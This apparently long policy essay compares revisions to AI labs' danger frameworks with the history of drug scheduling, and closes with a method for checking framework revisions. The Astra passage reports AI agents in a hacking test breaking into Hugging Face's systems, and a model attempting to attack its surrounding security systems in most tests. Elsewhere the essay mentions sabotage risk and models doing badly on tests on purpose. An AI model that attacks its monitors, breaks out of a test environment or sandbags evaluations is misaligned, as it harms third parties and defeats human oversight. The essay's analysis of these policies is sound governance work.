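Other organisations were adding the category as OpenAI removed it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches it if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing extra harm on a severe scale. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that companies which sign it must always assess for their most advanced models:

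- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so.

The 2026 persuasion results would therefore count differently in each framework. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, which compares a model with human persuaders, they rate above Medium. They do not by themselves reach Google DeepMind's threshold, because a donation to charity is not a severe harm. Under the EU code, which restores manipulation as a category, a company has to assess it whatever the results are, but sets its own threshold for acceptable risk.

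In May 2026, OpenAI dealt with the mismatch by announcing a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and a California law (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement lists the same four areas of risk as the code, which brings back manipulation as well as nuclear and radiological threats. But the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks, and it still omits manipulation.

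A bad result on manipulation would now have an uncertain effect. The Preparedness Framework has no level for manipulation, so the result could not trigger OpenAI's rule requiring safeguards before release. Any duty would have to come from the legal commitments. This is still an improvement on 2025, because a regulator can now ask about the code's four risks, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the Preparedness Framework. An OpenAI safety rating is therefore narrower in scope than the legal commitments.

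Anthropic also has no threshold for manipulation in its Responsible Scaling Policy and meets legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

### Anthropic's splits and new definitions

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times since 2023, mostly by dividing or rewording thresholds. The changelog in version 3.4 (2026) gives a reason for most of these changes.

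Anthropic's first revision, in October 2024, downgraded one threshold. Until then, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing, because it no longer thought that level of ability was dangerous enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI put the same ability on its research list six months later. The fact that two laboratories reached the same view is some evidence that the original threshold was too low, though they had similar reasons to want it higher.

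In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower one covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper one covered models that could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and efficiency. Anthropic also added a weapons threshold for models that would substantially help a moderately resourced state program. The existing weapons threshold covered help to people with only basic technical training.

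Unlike the new weapons threshold, which could only add duties, the split could reduce them, because it let Anthropic require less of a model that replaces junior researchers than of one that transforms the whole field. That distinction seems fair. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a more inconvenient promise, which was to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. It argued that capabilities don't come in neat levels. But the promise prevented the company from reaching a dangerous level before deciding how to recognise the next one, and a commitment to reconsider the whole list at each upgrade is a weaker substitute.

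On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

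Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model's weights. For the lower AI research threshold, the danger was sabotage by the model, which preventing theft would not address.

The second argument is sound, but the first has a gap. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not patch the leak as it can patch a jailbreak. The theft is less likely because only a few employees could do it, but it would be no less harmful. The timing also raises a question about motive, and the changelog does not contain enough information to settle it.

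In a policy page entry dated 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its lower AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company wanted. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of misalignment and explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the two AI research thresholds with one.

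A model that can do a junior researcher's work but has not transformed the field is now below the research threshold. It may still reach the new threshold for high-stakes sabotage if the company relies on it heavily. Anthropic then has to describe the model's abilities, its tendencies and the overall risk in a public Risk Report. Much of the old duty therefore still applies under another category, and an assessor who looked only at the merger would overestimate the loss.

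The larger change in version 3.0 was to the duties that follow when a model reaches a threshold. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. When a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy recommends that the industry use protections that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat. It commits Anthropic to the more modest standard of protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses.

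Anthropic gave three reasons: the ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that no company could meet alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

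Williams and Freund largely accept the argument. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but they worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, and says the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right, because if a promise was impossible to keep, it was also a mistake to let people rely on it.

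### Redefining "double"

The remaining AI research threshold has been reworded twice since. In version 3.0, one way to reach it was for AI to compress two years of progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant twice the progress.

Since July, Anthropic's threshold has required progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI contributed much. "Twice as fast" means as much progress in one year as in two years at the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so together they grow ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year, because two years of ninefold growth is 9 × 9.

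Suppose the easy discoveries have run out, and without AI the yearly factor would have fallen to 3. With AI's help it is still 9. AI has doubled the rate of progress, because one year now achieves what would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9). But overall progress is no faster than in the best earlier years, so the threshold is not met under the July wording.

Anthropic wants this threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, so it makes sense that the new wording excludes steady progress. But in the example, half of the laboratory's progress would come from AI, and its models might be writing much of the research on which its safety judgements depend. That danger exists however fast the laboratory is progressing, so the sabotage threshold has to cover it instead.

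This definition affects when some of Anthropic's commitments apply. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold. It must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. Its commitments to delay development depend on what its competitors are doing, and they apply only when it has a highly capable model or will soon have one.

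Outside assessors have been less confident than Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

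METR had wide access for this work, but readers cannot see most of the evidence it found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted this evidence to keep confidential information from competitors. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy uses a different comparison. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work a year ago, twice that pace would be more than twice the pace without AI.

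Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told US securities regulators on 10 November that it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research.

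The unit of assessment could then determine what Anthropic has to do. The threshold applies to the company's pace of progress, which it may "observe or expect", but the duty to get an outside review applies to models that cross the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any highly capable model, and the duty might not yet apply. Anthropic may well read its own policy more strictly, and it has already let METR review two reports. A simpler rule would apply the duty to the company once it has met the threshold. Anthropic's (2026) policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as the latest.

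### Astra and the present lists

The lists still differ in what they cover:

| Danger | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate risk |
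| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Research list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most surprising omission from Anthropic's column is cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but still finds it odd to leave them out in 2026. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 support his view.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's first steps were to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and to begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

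OpenAI was already dealing with a related failure. AI agents taking one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

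On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. In a newer test built from 20 recent flaws, it also discovered and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

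The 2025 wording probably affected Astra's classification as Critical. That level now requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the 2023 version required them "across all software projects", which no test could establish. Applying "many" still took some judgement, since the published examples mainly involve one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of caution. Under both versions, a model could also reach Critical by being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal, so Astra might have qualified under the old text anyway.

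The threshold's own effect on OpenAI's actions is less clear. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical, and it announced the rating together with its judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release. Smaller-scale training had resumed earlier, under stricter controls, after the two-week pause, though OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. The delays were expensive, and OpenAI acted before it was certain, but an outsider cannot tell which delays were due to the threshold and which to the Hugging Face break-in.

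The safeguards improved in OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The behaviour that had led to a real break-in was thus common in a model that OpenAI had rated only High for cybersecurity, below the Critical threshold.

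As a result, OpenAI has begun to set some duties without tying them to a category of danger. It now requires the new monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. This capability threshold is not in the 2025 framework. In August the company promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges its safeguards by stage: research, internal use and release. A danger is less likely to fall between two stages than between two categories, but OpenAI still has to decide which models are capable enough to need each safeguard.

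## How drug laws split and merged substances

Legislators have been revising the categories in drug laws for more than fifty years, compared with about three years for AI laboratories and their danger categories. In that time, sellers, police and courts have tested the boundaries between the legal categories.

### Schedules and classes

The US Controlled Substances Act sorts controlled substances into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for substances with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision, such as heroin and LSD. Substances in Schedules II to V have accepted medical uses and progressively lower risks of abuse and dependence. A substance with no medical use and little potential for abuse fits none of these descriptions.

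Congress can schedule a substance by passing a law. Otherwise the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a federal police agency, decides, but it normally has to ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a medical and scientific evaluation first. Congress's auditors found that the DEA had sided with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, according to Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*.

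Scheduling a substance imposes many rules at once. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026), people may handle Schedule I substances only in federally approved research, while doctors can generally prescribe substances in Schedules II through V. Everyone in the supply chain except the final user must register with the DEA, keep records and meet security rules.

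The UK Misuse of Drugs Act of 1971 sorts drugs into three classes, A, B and C, which are meant to reflect how harmful their misuse is. Ministers propose changes for Parliament to approve. They have to consult an expert body, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, but can ignore its advice, as they did when they moved cannabis from C back to B in 2009. The class sets the maximum prison term, which for possession is seven years for class A, five for B and two for C.

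Britain sets its rules on medical use in regulations separate from its criminal penalties, with their own schedules. Heroin can therefore be in class A, which carries the heaviest penalties, while British hospitals still give it to patients in severe pain. In the United States, the schedule that makes heroin a serious crime also rules out prescribing it. The British arrangement seems better to both medically minded critics and tougher ministers, since either can argue for changing the medical rules or the penalties without reopening the other.

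Under both laws, a drug's classification can depend on more than its molecule. In Britain, amphetamine is in class B, but preparations designed for injection are in class A. Until 2005, British shops openly sold fresh magic mushrooms, although their active compound, psilocin, was in class A and a dried mushroom could count as an illegal preparation of it. Both countries also exclude alcohol and tobacco from their systems, so nobody applies the criteria to them.

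### One drug at 100 to 1

Crack and powder are two forms of cocaine. Powder is a salt that people usually snort. Heating it with baking soda and water turns it into crack, which people smoke, so the drug reaches the brain faster and the effect is stronger and shorter.

The US Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 split crack from powder cocaine for sentencing. Trafficking 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder brought a minimum of five years in prison. The ten-year minimum started at 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder. Supporters argued that crack was more addictive, came with more violence, harmed unborn children more and was cheap enough to reach teenagers. Lawmakers considered ratios of 20 to 1 and 50 to 1 before settling on 100 to 1, and none of these ratios was based on a measurement of harm.

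Under these provisions, a dealer caught with 100 grams of pure powder faced no minimum term, but one who had converted it to crack faced at least ten years. The conversion yields about 89 grams of crack, because the base weighs less than the salt. Most crack is made from powder imported by someone higher in the trade, so a street seller could receive a longer sentence than the supplier.

The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, reported that crack offenders received an average of 122 months in 2006, compared with 85 months for powder offenders. About 82% of crack offenders were Black, compared with 27% of powder offenders. The averages also reflect differences in criminal records, weapons and drug amounts, so the 37-month gap does not isolate the ratio's effect. The commission nevertheless concluded in a series of reports that the law overstated crack's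 relative harm and mostly caught low-level sellers.

The split had some sound grounds, since smoking cocaine is more addictive than snorting it. But people can also inject powder, which acts about as fast as smoking, and the split did not address this. Research found that both forms had much the same effects on unborn children, and judges could already lengthen a sentence if a particular case involved violence. The difference in how people usually took the two forms justified some difference in treatment, but Congress set that difference at a factor of a hundred.

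The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams, which made the ratio about 18 to 1. The ratio was a compromise between senators who wanted equal treatment and senators who wanted 20 to 1. The dealer with 89 grams of crack now faces a five-year minimum but would still face no minimum for the powder.

In 2018 Congress let people sentenced under the old thresholds ask for shorter terms, and several thousand got them. Tarahrick Terry, who had been caught with just under 4 grams of crack, did not. That amount was too small to trigger a mandatory minimum, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2021 that the new thresholds had not changed the penalty for his offence. Some people caught with more crack could therefore seek a shorter term when he could not. The House of Representatives voted 361 to 66 that year to treat crack and powder cocaine equally, but the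 Senate never passed the bill. No later repeal appears to have become law, so the ratio is still 18 to 1.

### Hemp and marijuana at 0.3%

In 1976 the botanists Ernest Small and Arthur Cronquist set the line between two subspecies of cannabis at 0.3% THC (the main intoxicating compound) by dry weight of the young leaves. They acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary, but it was a reasonable way to sort plants in a collection.

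Congress used the same figure in 2018 to separate hemp, which became legal, from marijuana, which stayed in Schedule I. According to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), hemp was the cannabis plant and "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids, isomers" with at most 0.3% delta-9 THC (the usual form of THC) by dry weight. The definition suited makers of sweets even better than it suited farmers growing the plant for fibre.

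A 4-gram gummy can contain 12 milligrams of THC and still meet the 0.3% limit, though many people feel the effects of 5 milligrams. The sugar lowers the concentration of THC, just as the bank's cheap refunds lowered the average loss on payments. Other makers sold delta-8 THC, a close relative that the limit did not count and that they could make from CBD, a non-intoxicating compound in hemp. In 2022, a federal appeals court accepted that the plain text of the law allowed such products. Others sold flower rich in THCA, which turns into THC when smoked.

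Opponents call this the exploitation of a drafting error. Unlike a vendor who relabels a scoring module, though, the makers did change their products to fit the category. The definition was at fault because it was based on the share of one compound, while the danger depended on the dose of several.

Congress rewrote the definition in November 2025. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, describes the new limits, which answer the gaps almost one for one:

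| Gap in the 2018 definition | Products that used it | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counted only delta-9 THC | High-THCA flower | The 0.3% limit covers total THC, including THCA |
| Limited the share, not the amount | Gummies and drinks | At most 0.4 mg of THC and similar compounds per container |
| Covered derivatives however people made them | Delta-8 made from CBD | Compounds made outside the plant no longer count as hemp |

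NORML, which campaigns for looser marijuana laws, reports in *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026) that products containing compounds cannabis cannot produce naturally lost their status as hemp on 12 November 2026. Most of the other limits are due to apply from 11 December, after President Trump signed a one-month delay on 2 September (Hasse, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*, 2026).

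The US Hemp Roundtable, a trade group, told Reed that the limits would eliminate 95% of hemp-derived cannabinoid products and over $30 billion in revenue. An industry fighting a ban has reason to pick a high estimate, but even a much lower one would mean that a large market had developed under one clause of a farm law.

A gummy with 5 milligrams has 12.5 times the new 0.4-milligram limit. Because the limit applies to the container, a maker gains nothing by declaring smaller servings. Thirteen separately wrapped gummies of 0.4 milligrams would each comply, but few people will open thirteen packets for one dose. Makers can't easily avoid a per-unit cap by splitting a product when the cap is far below the smallest amount anybody wants.

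Such a low cap also catches products that hardly anyone worries about. A bottle of CBD oil with thirty doses, each with 0.02 milligrams of THC, contains 0.6 milligrams and exceeds the cap, although no dose could intoxicate an adult. A bill from November 2026 would instead raise the concentration limit to 1% and require a minimum age of 21, outside testing and child-resistant packaging. It was still in committee when Reed wrote.

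The DEA avoided the gummy problem when it announced in July 2026 that it would temporarily put 7-OH in Schedule I. This opioid occurs in trace amounts in the kratom tree, and shops sell it in concentrated forms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposed limit for processed products is 0.05% or 1 milligram. In a 4-gram gummy, 0.05% would allow 2 milligrams, so the 1-milligram limit applies instead, and adding sugar would not raise the amount of 7-OH allowed.

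### The same THC in four legal positions

Marijuana has been in Schedule I since 1970, mostly because of the words "currently accepted medical use", which the Controlled Substances Act does not define. The DEA read them strictly for decades. In 2023 HHS applied a looser test to the same words, found that marijuana met it, and recommended Schedule III.

The government proposed the move in 2024, but the hearing planned for January 2025 never took place. On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a narrower order, which put marijuana in Schedule III if it is in a federally approved medicine or comes under a state medical licence. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I. Delta-9 THC can now be in any of four legal positions under federal law:

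| Where the THC is | Position |
|---|---|
| A hemp product within the limits | Not controlled |
| Marijuana under a state medical licence | Schedule III |
| Marijuana without one, including state-legal recreational sales | Schedule I |
| Marinol, a capsule of synthetic THC | Schedule III |
| Syndros, the same compound as a liquid | Schedule II |

The difference between the second row and the third affects how much federal tax a business owes. Federal law bars businesses that traffic in Schedule I or II substances from deducting their ordinary expenses. Take a shop that sells $1 million of marijuana a year, pays $500,000 for it and spends $400,000 on rent and wages. A 21% tax on its $100,000 profit would be $21,000. Without the deduction for rent and wages, the shop owes 21% of $500,000, or $105,000, which is $5,000 more than its profit. The DEA notes in its order that the rule will no longer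 apply to holders of state medical licences. It will still apply to a recreational shop with the same plants and accounts, which gives that shop a strong reason to find more medical customers.

The DEA issued the order under its power to carry out drug treaties, which lets it choose a schedule "without regard to" the findings that the Act otherwise requires. It kept unlicensed marijuana in Schedule I partly because the treaty requires quotas and government control of crops. This split is odd as a classification by danger, though it may be good treaty law. HHS had evaluated the drug as a whole, including very strong products, and found nothing that made it less harmful when the seller has a licence. A licence can reduce contamination and sales to children, which is a reason for different controls and perhaps for a different schedule, but that schedule would then reflect the harm of a supply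 chain rather than the drug itself.

Whether the rest of marijuana will follow is still undecided. The DEA held new hearings in the summer, and its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page lists transcripts for eleven days. Hasse's *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026) reported in August that the government had asked the judge, in its closing brief, to recommend Schedule III for all marijuana. The judge then paused the case over the report by auditors who had found gaps in the written procedures for scheduling. He admitted the report but refused to reopen the hearing, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reported on 6 November that the last briefs were in. No recommendation appears to have followed by early December.

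Meanwhile, the April order is taking effect. On 30 October the DEA began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). Opponents are suing to block the order, and in October they and the government agreed on a schedule for written arguments (Angell, 2026, *Feds And Marijuana Opponents Agree On Briefing Schedule In Lawsuit*).

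### Merging against altered molecules

A chemist can slightly change a molecule listed as a controlled substance and sell the result until regulators list that too. In March 2022 the DEA asked HHS to evaluate five tranquillisers, including etizolam. The DEA listed them temporarily in July 2023, then extended the listing in July 2025 because the permanent one was unfinished. In 2026 DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* added a temporary listing for another, bromazolam. Governments have tried three ways of merging such variants into one category in advance.

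The US analogue law of 1986 groups substances by resemblance. It covers a substance if its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug and its effect is also substantially similar, or the seller claims or intends it to be. If the substance is meant for human consumption, courts treat it as a Schedule I drug. The law can cover new substances without anyone having to list them, but nobody knows for certain what is illegal until a jury has decided. Chemists disagree about what counts as "substantially similar", and in 1992 a federal court in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to a stimulant called AET after experts disagreed about its structure. In 2015 the Supreme Court made convictions harder by requiring proof about what the defendant knew.

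Sellers responded by labelling stimulants as "bath salts" or plant food, "not for human consumption", though the packets were too small and expensive for gardening. Congress amended the law in 2018 so that such a label alone does not prove that a product was not intended for human consumption, and courts can consider its marketing and price. The European Commission is similarly sceptical of exclusions in an AI provider's terms of service.

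A generic definition describes a family of molecules by their structure, so a chemist can check in advance whether a new compound belongs to it. In 2018 the DEA temporarily put fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I as a class, defined by changes at any of five places on the fentanyl molecule. If each place had only five possible substitutes, the class would have 6⁵ − 1, or 7,775, members besides fentanyl itself. Listing them one by one, at the rate the five tranquillisers were listed, would take thousands of years.

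The number of compounds is also why the DEA could not schedule the class permanently. The agency must first make findings about abuse, dependence and medical use, and nobody has studied most of these compounds. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress is not bound by those requirements. Congress extended the temporary order several times and made the scheduling permanent in July 2025.

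The ban seems to have curbed new fentanyl variants, as intended. Congress's auditors found in 2021 that police encounters with them had dropped by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. China, which banned the whole class in May 2019, deserves part of the credit. But deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising over those years because traffickers went on selling ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal.

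A ban on fentanyl variants as a class also covers the harmless ones. Early federal tests found that a few variants had little or no opioid effect, and scientists worried that the ban could keep them from finding a better overdose antidote within the class. Someone can also go to prison for a compound that no one has shown to be dangerous. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed pairing the permanent ban with a quick way to remove compounds that turned out to be harmless. The 2025 law made research registrations easier but left that procedure out, which looks like a mistake because a broad category is much easier to defend if harmless compounds can be removed from it.

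Britain has used generic definitions, which cover whole families of substances, since the 1970s. In 2009 it banned families of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, and makers moved to structures just outside the definition. The government widened the definition in 2013 and again in 2016, each time merging more compounds into the banned group to catch sellers. The 2016 version was so broad that it covered compounds pharmaceutical researchers were using for other purposes, so the government narrowed it in 2019.

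On a smaller scale, the DEA proposed to list 7-OH together with three related compounds. It had found no consumer sales of one of them, MGM-16, but a website had already advertised it for future sale, and the DEA wrote that leaving it out "would create a regulatory loophole". Four compounds are few enough to study one at a time, so the ordinary procedure may still be able to confirm or undo the choice to list them together.

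Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 classifies substances by effect. It bans the supply of anything that affects the mind, unless it is on a list of exemptions that includes alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. Even this broad category left a borderline case for the government to decide. Within months it had to rule on whether "poppers", which relax blood vessels and make people light-headed, act on the mind at all, and it accepted advice that their effect was too indirect to count.

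### Ranking drugs by harm

If drug classes are supposed to reflect harm, a natural approach is to measure the harm and classify the drugs again. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs until 2009, when the home secretary dismissed him after he publicly criticised the government's classification of cannabis. *Drug harms in the UK* (2010), by Nutt, King and Phillips, scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria.

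Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and the loss of jobs or relationships. Seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost. At a one-day workshop, a group of experts gave the most harmful drug on each criterion 100 points and placed the others between 0 and 100. They then weighted the criteria. A drug's overall score is

H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

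where s is the score on a criterion, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

In an example with two criteria, changing the weights reverses which drug ranks as worse. Drug X scores 100 for deaths and 20 for crime, and drug Y scores 50 and 60. With weights of 0.4 for deaths and 0.6 for crime, Y is worse, at 56 against 52. Swapping the weights makes X worse, at 68 against 54.

These are some of the published results, with each drug's British class at the time:

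| Drug | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | None |
| Heroin | 55 | A |
| Crack | 54 | A |
| Methamphetamine | 33 | A |
| Powder cocaine | 27 | A |
| Tobacco | 26 | None |
| Cannabis | 20 | B |
| Benzodiazepines | 15 | C |
| Ecstasy | 9 | A |
| LSD | 7 | A |
| Magic mushrooms | 6 | A |

The scores had almost no correlation with the legal classes (0.04). Crack scored twice as high as powder cocaine. The scores measure harm across Britain as a whole, not harm per gram, so they can't be compared directly with the American ratio, but they offer little support for a ratio of 18 to 1, let alone 100 to 1.

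Alcohol ranked first because it scored 46 for harm to others. It scored only 26 for harm to users, behind crack (37), heroin (34) and methamphetamine (32), so it would have ranked fourth if the experts had left out the seven criteria for harm to others. The ranking is less sensitive to the weights than to the choice of criteria. Harm to users had 46% of the total weight, and based on the published part scores, it would need about 70% before crack overtook alcohol.

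The list of drugs matters too, because the top of each scale is set by the worst drug on the list. If alcohol scores 100 on economic cost and heroin, the next worst, scores 40, then dropping alcohol raises heroin's score to 100, and the experts should cut that criterion's weight to 40% of what it was. If they keep the old weight, heroin looks more harmful although nothing about it has changed. Splitting a criterion can also change the weights people assign, as it did in the experiments on value trees.

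*Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011) rejected the whole approach of ranking drugs by harm. It argued that such different kinds of harm cannot be reduced to one number, and that even if they could, a ranking could not tell a government what to do. The damage a drug causes depends on how many people use it, how they use it and what the law is. Alcohol's score reflects tens of millions of legal drinkers. Part of heroin's comes from an illegal trade in which buyers do not know the strength of what they inject. A minister needs to know how the harm would change under a different law, and a score measured under the present law does not show this.

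Nutt replied, in effect, that an imperfect ranking is still useful. Governments already rank drugs when they put them into classes, and an open ranking whose scores and weights anyone can dispute is better than one with no visible reasons. This is a good reply to the complaint about single numbers, because a three-class system also gives each drug a single value, and a cruder one. It does not answer the complaint about policy. Alcohol's score of 72 is not an argument for banning it, and Nutt did not treat it as one.

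The ranking is therefore more useful for finding anomalies than for setting penalties. A minister who keeps LSD in the same class as heroin should have to explain why, though there may be a good reason. Rankings had the same limit when HHS compared marijuana with other drugs in 2023. Marijuana was near the bottom on overdoses, hospital visits and several other measures, but the order of the drugs varied between databases and often didn't match their schedules. HHS ultimately based its judgment on the evidence as a whole, not on a cutoff score for Schedule III.

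### From molecules to use cases

Limits on AI failure rates have much the same weakness as limits on THC concentration. A developer can lower the failure rate by adding easy prompts to the tests, just as a confectioner can lower the concentration by adding sugar. A second limit, on the number of serious failures, would prevent this. The European Commission's plan to assess an agent's linked actions together resembles the control of whole classes of drugs, and it also needs a way to exempt the harmless members of a group.

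The British separation of penalties from medical access is also worth copying. A laboratory could decide how well to guard a model's weights separately from who may use the model, so that a high rating for one danger would not lead to restrictions that do nothing to reduce it. The dispute over Nutt's ranking applies to any table of AI risks sorted by severity, because the most harmful use is not necessarily the one where a new rule would help most.

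Drug classification differs from AI use-case classification because a molecule stays the same whatever the seller calls it, while a use case exists only in a description. If a packet of "plant food" contains a listed stimulant, two competent laboratories will agree that it does, and a seller who wants to leave the category has to pay a chemist for a new compound. A vendor of hiring software can change "ranks applicants" to "organises CVs" in an afternoon without changing the code, and no instrument will detect the difference.

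A model's weights are closer to a molecule, since an assessor can confirm that two copies are identical. It is harder to establish what the weights can do, because test results depend on the prompts, the tools and the testers' effort, and a model may do badly on purpose. Drug assessors can also draw on decades of records on deaths and hospital visits, whereas a laboratory often has to rate a model before anyone outside has used it.

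Drug law is a better guide to AI risk assessment where it, too, classifies by description, as with the licence that moves marijuana from Schedule I to III and the label on the bath salts. Chemistry could not settle either case, so officials looked at inspections and sales records for the licence, and at price and advertising for the label. An authority that doubts a vendor's stated purpose would likewise have to ask how customers use the tool, what the sales staff promise them and which output the recruiters open first.

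## Checking one revised framework for deliberate recategorization

Someone who doubts a single revision of a laboratory's danger framework has only the old text, the new text and any test results the laboratory has published. An authority can check a vendor's description statistically against years of sales records, but one revision is too few cases for that. A close comparison can still show whether the change mattered and how well the stated reason holds up.

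1. Collect the dated versions. The right baseline is the last version from before the company had test results for the model in question, because a later one may already reflect them.
2. Build a crosswalk from the old text to the new one, including definitions, thresholds, exclusions and duties as well as category names.
3. Rate the same evidence under both versions.
4. If the verdict flips, apply the edits one at a time to find the one responsible. It may be a reworded threshold that nobody is arguing about.
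5. Establish what the author knew at the time, such as recent test results, a coming release or the cost of the old duty.
6. Apply the stated reason to every other category. A good reason for removing one category should also remove any others that it fits.

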